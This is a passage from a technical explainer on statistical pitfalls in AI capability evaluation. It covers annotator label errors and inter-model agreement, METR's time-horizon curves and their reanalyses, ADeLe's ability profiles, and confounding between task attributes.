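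*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agreement between different models is good evidence that their labels are correct, using 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring sessions. The task was to label why a student had gone wrong, such as a procedural slip or a gap in understanding, or to record that the excerpt did not contain enough information. Two people labelled every excerpt separately, then settled their 29 disagreements without seeing any model's labels. Three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5, worked from the same codebook.

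Cohn and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Pairs of models agreed with each other at 0.755 to 0.781. Each model's agreement with the human labels was only 0.524 to 0.597, and a stronger Gemini model with its reasoning set to the maximum got 0.594. The models tended to make the same mistake, marking a conceptual gap where people did not.

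The two people had agreed at only 0.588 before their discussion, and Cohn and colleagues had deliberately picked many excerpts of the kinds that are hardest to tell apart. A reader could agree with the models on some of these excerpts. But the three models learned from much the same text, so their judgments are not independent. When an evaluator labels items with several such models, agreement among them is weaker evidence that the labels are right than it seems.

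ADeLe's levels also depend on language models being able to judge how hard an item is for people. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had models sort questions from a college admission test of reading and writing into easy, medium and hard. The test's 1,443 questions already had difficulty levels, which served as the reference. On a version of kappa that penalises large misses more heavily, the best language model, GPT-4.1, scored 0.578. ConvBERT, a much smaller model they had trained on part of the questions, scored 0.625. That difference is small for a comparison on about 217 questions.

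More troubling, GPT-5.4 did worse than the older GPT-4.1 at default settings. It tended to underestimate difficulty and did especially poorly on the hard questions. Wang and colleagues connect this with the models' growing ability, since a model that can answer nearly every question easily will rate nearly all of them as easy. ADeLe's rubrics may protect against this because they cover one demand at a time. Still, an evaluator who relabels old items with a stronger model can't assume that the new labels are better.

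### What random errors do to a gap

Suppose a system gets 90% of items right when an attribute is absent and 50% when it is present, and the test has 500 items of each kind. An annotator mislabels 15% of the items in each group, at random. The 500 items labelled as having the attribute are now a mixture, and so are the other 500:

- Labelled as having the attribute: 0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 90% = 56%
- Labelled as lacking it: 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 50% = 84%

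The true gap is 40 points and the observed gap is 28. When the two groups are the same size and have the same labelling error rate *e*, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, so it disappears at an error rate of 50%, when the labels are random. A bigger test measures the observed gap more precisely but does not bring it closer to the true gap.

Labelling errors distort the results much more when the attribute is rare. If only 100 of the 1,000 items have the attribute, an annotator with the same error rate correctly identifies 85 of them but also gives the label to 135 ordinary items. The observed rates are then about 75% and 89%, so a 40-point gap appears to be less than 15 points. An evaluator who saw those figures could easily dismiss a serious weakness.

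### Errors linked to the results

Random errors make a real weakness look smaller, but on average they do not create a false one. Errors that depend on whether the system succeeded can. Suppose a system gets 70% of items right whether or not the attribute is present, again with 500 items of each kind. An annotator who has seen the system's answers looks for a reason for each failure and wrongly attaches the label to 30% of the failed items that lack the attribute. This moves 45 failures into the group labelled as having the attribute. The system now appears to succeed on 64% of the items labelled with the attribute and 77% of the rest, though the attribute makes no difference.

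An annotator that has never seen the answers can still distort the results if it overlooks the same things as the tested system. For example, a question may contain a trap that both models miss, so the annotator labels it undemanding and the system fails it. In the earlier example of a system with rates of 90% and 50%, suppose the annotator misses the attribute in 100 of the 250 items that the system fails because of it. The observed rates become 75% and 62.5%, which shrinks the gap from 40 points to 12.5. Worse, the system now seems to fail easy items for no reason.

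In ADeLe, GPT-4o was both the annotator and one of the 15 systems tested. Zhou and colleagues therefore checked whether its disagreements with the human consensus correlated with its own failures. They found an average correlation of −0.06 across the 18 scales and concluded that the two are mostly unrelated.

The average correlation is not very informative here, because positive and negative values cancel out. The correlations range from −0.35 for attention and scan to 0.38 for applied sciences. With 50 items per scale, chance alone would put about one of the 18 correlations beyond about 0.28 in either direction, but five are that large, so some link is likely on a few scales. This link is probably not the main reason the labels fit GPT-4o's results so well, since GPT-4o was also the most predictable of the 15 systems when DeepSeek-V3 did the labelling.

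### Blind labelling, more annotators and a human-labelled subsample

The simplest precaution is to label items before any system has taken the test, or at least to hide the answers and scores from the annotator. ADeLe's annotator worked blind in this sense. Human checkers should not see the model's label either, because they may drift towards it. Blind labelling prevents an annotator from explaining failures after the fact, but it does not address blind spots that the annotator shares with the system under test. For those, an annotator from a different model family is better, and human annotators are better still.

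Using several annotators helps if their errors are independent. If three annotators are each wrong 15% of the time, their majority vote will be wrong on only about 6% of items, and the 28-point gap in the first example would rise to 35 points. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority vote is no more accurate than a single annotator. The results of Cohn and colleagues suggest that a panel of language models falls between these two cases.

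The remedy that does most is to have people label a random subsample of the items and use it to correct the estimates for the whole test. In the first example, the subsample would show that about 85% of the labels in each group are right. The evaluator then has two equations, with *a* for success without the attribute and *b* for success with it:

0.85*a* + 0.15*b* = 84%
0.15*a* + 0.85*b* = 56%

The solution is *a* = 90% and *b* = 50%. This works only if the errors are unrelated to the results. If they might be related, the evaluator has to estimate the error rates separately for items the system passed and items it failed. In the example with the invented gap, people would find that 45 of the 195 failures labelled as having the attribute do not have it. Moving those 45 back restores 70% in both groups.

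A small subsample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If people check 100 items and find 15 wrong labels, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 22%, and the corrected gap anywhere from 33 to 50 points. At the pace of ADeLe's raters, one person would take one to two hours to rate 100 items on one scale, so a larger check is feasible for the few attributes that matter most to a decision. The evaluator also has to draw the subsample at random or reweight it. ADeLe's 900 ratings, for example, deliberately over-represent rare levels.

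The correction gives the result that human labels would have produced for the whole test, so the corrected result is only as good as those labels. Zhou and colleagues write in the preprint that the levels have no ground truth and that people are not the gold standard.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a way to measure how much of a model's error comes from the task itself. They give the model's instructions to two people who had no part in making the reference labels, and count how often these people miss the reference label by one level and how often by two or more. They count these separately because a one-level miss usually reflects a blurred boundary between levels, whereas a larger one suggests that the annotator misunderstood the attribute.

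If the model misses by one level on 20% of items and people do so on 10%, the formula attributes 10/(10 + 20) of the model's errors, or about 7 percentage points, to the ambiguity of the task and the other 13 to the model. The formula is rough because it attributes exactly half of the model's errors to the task whenever people and the model miss equally often, and it doesn't account for whether they miss the same items. The extra ratings are valuable even without the formula, because they show how much agreement is reasonable to expect.

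### Faulty items that look like weaknesses

Even perfect labels would not help if the answer keys were wrong. Suppose a system answers 95% of all questions correctly, but the key is wrong for one in ten of the questions labelled demanding and for none of those labelled easy. If the system never gives the wrong answer that the key lists, it will score 95% on the easy questions and 85.5% on the demanding ones. About two thirds of its recorded failures on the demanding questions are then correct answers marked wrong. This pattern is plausible because correct keys are hardest to write for demanding questions. The stronger the system, the larger the share of its recorded failures that come from bad keys.

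ADeLe's supplement contains a likely example of a bad question. It asks which position the Estonian politician Siim Kallas held after that of foreign minister. The accompanying passage lists his ministerial posts without dates, and the answer printed with the question, apparently the key, is a post at the European Commission that began in 2004. But Kallas had already become finance minister in 1999 and prime minister in 2002. People and GPT-4o both gave the item level 3 for everyday knowledge, and GPT-4o failed it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that in such cases some other demand may have been too high for the model, but a bad question is a simpler explanation.

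Item-by-item results from many systems can expose such faults. On a sound item, systems that do well on the rest of the test should succeed more often than systems that do badly. If the right answer is B but the answer key lists C, this pattern reverses, because strong systems choose B and are marked wrong while weak ones guess and sometimes pick C. For each item, an analyst can compute the correlation between passing it and the score on all the other items, then have a person check the items where it is negative. A correlation near zero is also a warning, often of an ambiguous question.

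This kind of item analysis is one of the main uses for an archive like OpenEval. OpenEval averages about 67 responses per item, which is enough to flag suspect items but not to establish that they are faulty. With so few responses, thousands of sound items could show a negative correlation by chance. The method also misses a wrong answer key if every system fails the item, since strong and weak systems then score the same.

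Evaluators also should not delete the flagged items automatically. Strong systems sometimes fail where weaker ones succeed, for instance by assuming that a plain question contains a trick, and removing every such item would hide the kind of weakness that the labels are meant to reveal.

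## How is success estimated along one attribute?

The simplest way to estimate a success curve is to sort the test items by their labels and compute the success rate in each group, or bin. Suppose a system passes 12 of the 20 tasks that take a person about an hour. Its success rate in that bin is 60%, and a common formula gives the 95% confidence interval:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here the margin is 21 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 81%. With 500 tasks, the margin would shrink to about 4 points.

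This formula (the Wald interval) is unreliable when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If the system passes all 20 tasks, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though 20 successes don't prove that the system never fails. The Wilson interval works better in such cases, and here it runs from 84% to 100%.

Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent results can make the margin of error too small. Evaluators often run each task several times because a language model may pass on one attempt and fail on the next. Six runs on each of ten tasks give 60 results, and if half are successes, the formula gives a margin of 13 points. But if the system nearly always gets the same result when it repeats a task, there are only about ten independent results, and the margin is 31 points.

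In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found strong repetition of this kind in METR's data on software tasks. A system's runs on a task were all successes or all failures in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and the success rate depended only on the task's length.

The analyst also has to choose how wide to make the bins. Wide bins mix 10-minute tasks with 50-minute ones, and narrow bins contain few tasks. Fitting one curve to all the results avoids this choice, but the analyst has to assume a shape for the curve.

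### The logistic curve

The usual choice for task length is a logistic curve:

logit p = a − b log2(t)

Logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), and t is the task's length in minutes. Each doubling of the length lowers the logit by b, so b sets how steeply the curve falls. The number a sets how high the curve lies.

For a system with a = 6 and b = 1, a 50% success rate means even odds and a logit of 0, so log2(t) = 6 and the 50% horizon, t, is 64 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of about 1.39, so log2(t) = 4.61 and the 80% horizon is about 24.5 minutes.

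The equation is close to the Rasch model, but it uses measured task length instead of a difficulty inferred from results, and each system can have its own slope. The 50% horizon is the system's ability, expressed in minutes.

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on the slope, b. If two systems both have a 50% horizon of 64 minutes, the one with b = 1 has an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes (2.6 times shorter), and the one with b = 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes (five times shorter). Someone who needs reliable work on 20-minute tasks would prefer the system with b = 1.

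### METR's time horizon

METR popularized this kind of curve with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files, take seconds. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours, and the longest tasks take 30 hours.

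To label the tasks, Kwa and colleagues timed skilled professionals on more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so successes in 30 and 120 minutes give a length of 60 minutes. Each AI system tried each task about eight times. The researchers gave less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones, so that nine variants of one task count as much as three unrelated tasks.

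A hierarchical bootstrap estimates the uncertainty. A program draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, and fits the curve again. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results gives the confidence interval. Resampling families and tasks as well as runs avoids counting repeated runs of the same task as independent evidence.

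GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. Over that period, the horizon of the best systems doubled about every 207 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of about 0.5 to 0.7. The logistic curves fitted fairly well, except for a jump in success rates at one minute, where the tasks start to come from a different collection.

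In January 2026, METR (2026) released an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, but the estimate for the whole period since 2019 barely changed.

### What a horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a skilled person who is new to the project, such as a recent hire, not how long a system can work on its own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group publishes its estimates, AI systems typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most office work.

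Even among tasks close to a model's horizon in length, the chance of success can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of tasks. Whether GPT-5 can do a task evidently depends heavily on factors other than length.

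The estimates become very uncertain once a system passes nearly every task. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, so there is little evidence about where success drops to half. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

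Small decisions in the analysis also matter more near the ceiling. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fitted curve. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

METR changed its tasks in November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Citing the news outlet The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a time horizon of about a working week for recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

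That estimate of a week applies to tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked systems to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A curve fitted to task length alone would not have predicted either failure.

### Errors in the human times

Each task is labelled with its length. In the suite of 228 tasks, 29% of these labels are expert estimates, because METR had no valid timings or too few people completed the task. Cotra notes that these estimates are more common for long tasks, which determine the horizons of recent systems.

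The times also depend on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own software tasks, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The AI systems' results were consistent with the contractors' times.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how much such errors could change METR's results. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the times were all off by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3.

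The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected because multiplying every human time by the same number multiplies every horizon by that number and doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the labels for long tasks would be too short, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether this happened.

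### When equal steps in time are not equal steps in difficulty

METR's equation also assumes that each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For comparison, they used a version of METR's curve in which all systems share one slope, because it had predicted unseen results better than a version with separate slopes.

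In their first alternative, they replaced log2(t) with a flexible function f:

logit p = a − b f(log2(t))

Each system has its own a, but all 26 share b and f. The function f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can be steep in some places and flat in others but never turns downwards. METR had found no improvement with a separate spline for each system, probably because each had too little data. Sharing one spline lets every system's results contribute to its shape.

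The second alternative also gives each task its own latent difficulty, which makes it an item response model with task length as a predictor. Tasks of the same length scatter around f, and tasks from one family can all be somewhat easier or harder than their length suggests. The model also accounts for repeated runs being similar. Nguyen and Fithian calculate a system's success curve by averaging its chance of success over the difficulties that a new task of a given length might have.

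The fitted function is nearly straight over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's suite, tasks that take a person 25 minutes were barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take 3 minutes.

To check whether the flexible curves were just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They compared the predictions on 12 measures, which combined four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both alternatives did better than the straight line on all 12.

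Winning 12 out of 12 comparisons is decent evidence, but weaker than it sounds, because all the measures use the same results. For most individual systems, the confidence interval for the improvement includes zero. The gains were largest for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the three curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis barely changes the horizons of recent systems.

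A tenfold rise in horizon always looks the same on METR's chart, but the gain in success it represents depends on the slope of the curve. Suppose a system passes 50% of 3-minute tasks and 45% of 30-minute tasks. If its successor does only five points better on both, the horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes. With a steeper curve, say with b = 0.6, a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours means that success goes from 50% to 88% on 30-minute tasks and from 12% to 50% on 5-hour tasks.

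METR's chart may record the systems' abilities more accurately than their time horizons in minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the systems' abilities (the a values) from their second model, they reproduced METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). Their own horizons, which take the flat stretch into account, differ more from METR's. A straight line fitted to a bent relationship can still place systems correctly relative to each other, because each system's position depends on its results on all the tasks.

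The cause of the flat stretch is unknown. It may be the particular tasks METR chose in that range or errors in the human times for those tasks, and the stretch may not appear in another test. Tasks longer than 30 hours could also have a flat or steep stretch, so the November suite needs the same check. In other fields, length may be a poor predictor of success. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on questions about videos.

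### A constant chance of failure

The logistic curve describes how success falls with length but gives no reason for it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simpler curve with a mechanism behind it. If a long task is a chain of small steps, and the system has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, success decays like a radioactive substance:

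p = 0.5^(t/h)

The 50% horizon h is then the system's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so a system that completes day-long tasks half the time would complete two-day tasks a quarter of the time.

Because the curve has no separate slope parameter, the 80% horizon must be about 0.322 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considers this close enough to 0.322, given the noise in the data.

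The table compares Ord's curve with two logistic curves for a system whose 50% horizon is 64 minutes.

| Task length | Logistic, b = 1 | Logistic, b = 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| 16 minutes | 88% | 77% | 84% |
| 64 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 12% | 23% | 6% |
| 512 minutes | 5% | 14% | 0.4% |

METR's systems mostly resemble the middle column. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons that were 0.17 to 0.25 of the 50% horizons, always below the 0.322 that Ord's constant failure rate implies. This means the systems were less reliable on short tasks than a constant rate would predict. However, the systems all took the same tasks, so their results are not independent evidence against a constant rate, and Ord compared the curves with the data by eye, without a formal test.

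Ord suggests that the mechanism could still hold if some tasks are harder per minute than others. Each task could have its own constant failure rate, while the average success rate over all tasks would fall quickly at first, as the hard tasks fail, and slowly later. This would lower the ratio between the horizons, and it fits GPT-5's record of always passing some two-hour tasks and always failing others. It also makes the theory much harder to test, because almost any gently falling curve could come from a suitable mixture of tasks.

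The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For the system in the table, the length of task it completes 99% of the time is 2.6 minutes on the first curve, 19 seconds on the second and 56 seconds on Ord's. A 99% horizon calculated from the 50% horizon therefore depends mostly on which curve the analyst picked. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

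### How ADeLe turns a curve into an ability

Every METR task has one length, but every ADeLe item has a level on 18 scales. An item on chemistry may also demand a lot of logical reasoning, and a failure on it could come from either. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by choosing a different set of items for each scale, which they call the dominant slice. The procedure for one scale, such as knowledge of natural sciences, goes as follows:

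1. Sort the items by their level on that scale.
2. At each level, drop the items that have a higher level on any other scale. An item with 3 for natural sciences and 4 for logical reasoning is dropped.
3. Compute the system's success rate on the remaining items at each level.
4. Give every level the same weight, however many items it has, but reduce the weight of levels with fewer than 100 items.
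5. Add an artificial point with a success rate of zero at level 20, give it half the total weight, and fit a falling logistic curve.
6. Read off the level at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the system's ability.

For the last step, Zhou and colleagues actually use the area under the curve, which is usually close to the level where the curve crosses 50%. If the curve has slope k and crosses 50% at level m, the area from level 0 upwards is ln(1 + exp(km))/k. With m = 4.3 and k = 0.7, this is about 4.4. The two measures differ more for weak systems, which score higher by area. With the same slope, a system whose curve crosses 50% at level 0 would get an ability of about 1.

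In the 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta. On the natural-science scale, the second step leaves about 3,785 of ADeLe's 16,108 items. None of these are at level 0 or 1, so the curve is based on four success rates, one for each level from 2 to 5. The curve crosses 50% at level 4.3, which is the model's estimated ability. This estimate applies only to items on which no other demand is higher.

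Llama passed 62% of these items. Zhou and colleagues point out that its average would fall below 40% if someone repeated the 699 level 5 items another 500 times. Level 5 items would then make up more than 99% of the test, so the average would be close to Llama's success rate at that level. Its ability would still be 4.3, because copying items changes neither the success rate at level 5 nor that level's weight in the fit. METR's curve does not weight levels equally, though its lower weight for large task families serves a similar purpose.

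ADeLe also estimates each system's abilities from that system's results alone. In Nguyen and Fithian's models, all systems share a slope and a spline, so adding a new system can slightly change the horizons of old ones.

### Testing the assumptions behind ADeLe's abilities

Copies are an easy case because they are exactly as hard as the originals. If a test designer added 700 new level 5 items from another benchmark, Llama might pass 20% of them or 60%, and its ability would change. Zhou and colleagues call ability invariant to the mix of tasks, but this holds only if items with the same label are about equally hard on average. GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks show how much difficulty can vary among items with the same label. ADeLe's filter on the other 17 scales should reduce this variation.

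The filter also lets the other demands rise along the curve. No item at level 2 demands more than level 2 of anything, but an item at level 5 may demand level 5 of natural science, logical reasoning and attention together. A system with excellent knowledge of chemistry but poor logic could therefore have a falling natural-science curve, and its estimated "ability" in natural science would partly reflect its logic.

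Guessing raises ability estimates on multiple-choice questions. A system that knows the answer to 44% of ten-option questions and guesses the rest will pass about 50% of them, and with four options it needs to know only a third to do the same. The fitted curve falls to zero at high levels, whereas actual success levels off near the guessing rate. Psychometricians use a version of the logistic curve with a floor for guessing, which would suit these items better.

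The artificial point at level 20 hardly affects the fit for a system like Llama, even though it carries half the weight and nobody observed that result. A logistic curve that crosses 50% at level 4.3 and is at 38% at level 5 has already fallen to about 0.002% by level 20, so it passes very close to the artificial point anyway.

The artificial point matters a great deal for a system that still does well at the top of the scale. Suppose a system passes 90% of items at level 5. Without the artificial point, the observed results might not show where its success falls to 50%, or whether it falls at all. A logistic curve that goes through 90% at level 5 and 1% at level 20 crosses 50% at level 9.9. If the analyst put the 1% at level 10 instead, the curve would cross 50% at level 6.6. The system's results are the same in both cases, so the choice of artificial point alone changes its estimated ability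 by more than three levels.

Several of the published abilities are above 5, but ADeLe has no separate levels there, and the fit treats every item labelled 5+ as level 5. If a tenth as many people could answer the questions at each further level, an ability of 7 would refer to questions that one person in a million can answer. It is safer to read any ability above 5 as "beyond the test", much as METR does with horizons above 16 hours. Strong systems of late 2026 would probably have many such abilities, and the artificial point would largely determine their values.

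### Ability profiles of 15 older systems

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, on ADeLe. Six were OpenAI models, from the early Babbage-002 to the reasoning model o1, and five were Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The other four were versions of Qwen, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of its larger model R1. Overall success rates ranged from 10.2% for Babbage-002 to 84.3% for o1.

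A system's 18 abilities make up its ability profile. Abilities on the knowledge scales rose mostly with model size. The reasoning models were clearly better at quantitative and logical reasoning, as one would expect, and also at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. Even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed these gains. The result for modelling minds is tentative because that scale had only about 300 items.

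The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model passed 69.8% of all items and Llama-3.1-405B passed 68.3%, though Llama has almost 30 times as many parameters. The general pattern suggests that Qwen's score came mainly from reasoning and Llama's from knowledge. The comparison can't show how much of Qwen's advantage in reasoning comes from DeepSeek's training, because the two models also differ in their original training data and design.

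The curves differed in steepness as well as position. The curves for attention and scan, and for knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, were steep and similar across systems. On these scales, most systems passed items at levels 1 and 2 and failed those at level 5. The curves for social sciences were the flattest, so an ability of 4 in social sciences predicts less reliably whether a system will pass a particular item than an ability of 4 in attention and scan. The profile doesn't show this difference because it has only one number per scale.

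In both the Llama and Qwen families, the largest model was only marginally more able than the next largest. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns from size alone. The Llama comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the 90-billion-parameter model comes from a later release than the 405-billion-parameter model, and improvements between releases could hide part of that effect.

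## How are attributes that occur together separated?

Suppose a system gets 90% of familiar items right and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and item length doesn't affect its accuracy. In the test, 80% of the long items are unfamiliar, compared with 20% of the short items. The system will score 58% on long items and 82% on short ones. An evaluator who looks at length alone will see a 24-point gap and may well conclude that the system can't handle long tasks.

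When two attributes occur together, the effect of one can look like an effect of the other. Statisticians call this confounding. It can also hide a real effect. Suppose a system scores 24 points lower on long items than on short ones, whatever the topic, but 80% of the long items are on familiar topics and only 20% of the short ones are. If the system then scores 58% on both long and short items, length appears to have no effect.

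How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If an office's long tasks are unfamiliar as often as the long items in the first test, 58% is a good forecast for them. But splitting those tasks into short ones will not help the system.

### Comparing like with like

The oldest remedy is to compare items that differ in one attribute and match on the other. With 100 long and 100 short items, the first example looks like this:

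| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 items, 90% correct | 20 items, 50% correct |
| Long | 20 items, 90% correct | 80 items, 50% correct |

Within each column (a stratum), the gap between long and short items is zero. Comparing within strata loses precision because two of the four cells are small. The margin of error on the effect of length is about 13 points, compared with 10 if every cell had 50 items. If all the long items were unfamiliar and all the short ones familiar, no analysis of this test could separate the effects of length and familiarity.

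The number of strata also grows quickly as attributes are added. ADeLe's 18 scales with six levels each allow about 100 trillion combinations, but the set has only 16,108 items. ADeLe's slices therefore only require that no other demand be higher than the one under study.

Regression copes with more attributes by assuming a shape for their effects. With "long" and "unfamiliar" each coded as 1 or 0, an analyst could fit:

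logit p = a − b × long − c × unfamiliar − d × long × unfamiliar

In the example, a and c are both about 2.2, and b and d are zero. The last term is an interaction, which lets length matter more on unfamiliar items than on familiar ones. If the system got 90% of familiar items right at any length, but 50% of short unfamiliar items and 20% of long unfamiliar ones, b would still be zero and d would be about 1.4. An analyst who left out the interaction would wrongly conclude that length also lowers accuracy on familiar items.

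Whether two attributes interact can depend on the scale used to measure success. If length halves the odds of success on every item, a logistic regression has no interaction between length and familiarity. But success would fall from 90% to 82% on familiar items and from 50% to 33% on unfamiliar ones, so in percentage points length hurts about twice as much on unfamiliar items. A regression will also give predictions for combinations that hardly occur in the test, such as long familiar items, but these depend mostly on the assumed form of the equation.

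The accuracy of the labels limits both remedies. If an annotator gets familiarity wrong on 15% of items at random, the long items labelled "unfamiliar" are still more likely to be truly unfamiliar than the short ones. Comparing long and short items within each group then shows a length effect of 15 points when the true effect is zero, so adjusting for the label removes only 9 of the 24 false points.

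### Changing the mixture by resampling

A third option is to draw a smaller test from the original. Taking 20 items from each of the four cells makes long and short items equally likely to be unfamiliar, but discards 120 of the 200 items. An evaluator can then raise the share of one attribute, keep the other fixed, and measure how the score changes.

Kovatchev and Lease (2024), in *Benchmark Transparency*, used a simpler version of this on older models. They tested 125 models on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and 10 models on MultiNLI, a sentence-inference test. For each of the six computed dimensions described earlier, such as ambiguity and perplexity, they sorted a test's items along that dimension, cut the sorted list into ten equal parts, and scored every model on each part. For comparison, they drew 200 random samples, each the size of one part.

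The first two numeric columns give the standard deviation, in points, of a model's score across the ten parts. The last column gives the number of parts on which the ranking of the SQuAD models differed significantly from the overall ranking.

| Dimension | SQuAD score | MultiNLI score | SQuAD rankings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 12.5 | 21.0 | 7 |
| Discriminability | 10.6 | 7.4 | 7 |
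| Ambiguity | 8.3 | 4.9 | 3 |
| Disagreement among annotators | 6.6 | 7.7 | 9 |
| Perplexity | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Length | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Random samples | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Changing the scoring metric moved scores by 2.8 points on SQuAD and 0.1 on MultiNLI, much less than the top four dimensions did. Differences along the six dimensions also helped predict a model's score on a new topic or source. The average error of these predictions on SQuAD was 4.1 points, compared with 5.9 for assuming the score would stay the same.

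These results are good evidence that the mixture of items matters, but they explain little about why, because most of the influential dimensions come from the behaviour of other models. Length, which anyone can measure from the item itself, hardly mattered.

Kovatchev and Lease also did not hold the other five dimensions fixed when they varied one. This was acceptable because they found no correlation between the dimensions in either test. Judged attributes, however, are likely to be correlated. For instance, questions that need a lot of specialist knowledge often also need more reasoning.

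### METR's messiness analysis

METR's longer software tasks also tend to be messier, meaning they have more of the complications of real work. To separate the effects of length and messiness, Kwa and colleagues tested whether messier tasks have lower success rates than their length alone would predict.

Two contractors and a researcher marked METR's longer tasks (those that take people a minute or more) for 16 yes-or-no properties. These included whether the agent could easily make a mistake it can't undo, whether the environment changes while the agent does nothing, whether an opponent exploits weak play, and whether the agent lacks a way to check its answer. A task's messiness score is the number of properties it has. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

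They then subtracted the success rate predicted by task length alone from the observed rate. The difference fell by about 8 points with each added property. Messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

The true effect of messiness could be larger or smaller than this estimate. The researchers fitted the effect of length first, so their method attributes to length any loss that long tasks and messy tasks share. If length and messiness had a correlation of 0.5, the method would recover only about three quarters of the effect of messiness. However, the researchers chose properties that they expected to trouble the AI systems of the time, and they acknowledge that this probably exaggerates the effect.

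The score also gives all 16 properties the same weight, so it can't show which ones lower performance. The straight line can't continue far beyond the tasks in the test, because at 8 points per property it would predict a 96-point loss for a research paper with 12 of them.

The trend over time is more informative than the size of the drop. Kwa and colleagues divided the tasks into a messier and a less messy half. Systems did worse on the messier half, but on tasks that take people less than an hour, their success rate rose by about 40 points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. The data end there, and the researchers expected the messiness adjustment to work less well for much later models, so the 8-point figure is not a reliable estimate for the systems of late 2026.

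### Difficulty as a sum of demands

Psychometricians have a model in which the labels themselves determine how hard an item is. The linear logistic test model, which Fischer published in 1973, keeps the formula of the Rasch model but replaces each item's free difficulty with a weighted sum of its demands:

difficulty = w0 + w1 × reasoning steps + w2 × unfamiliar

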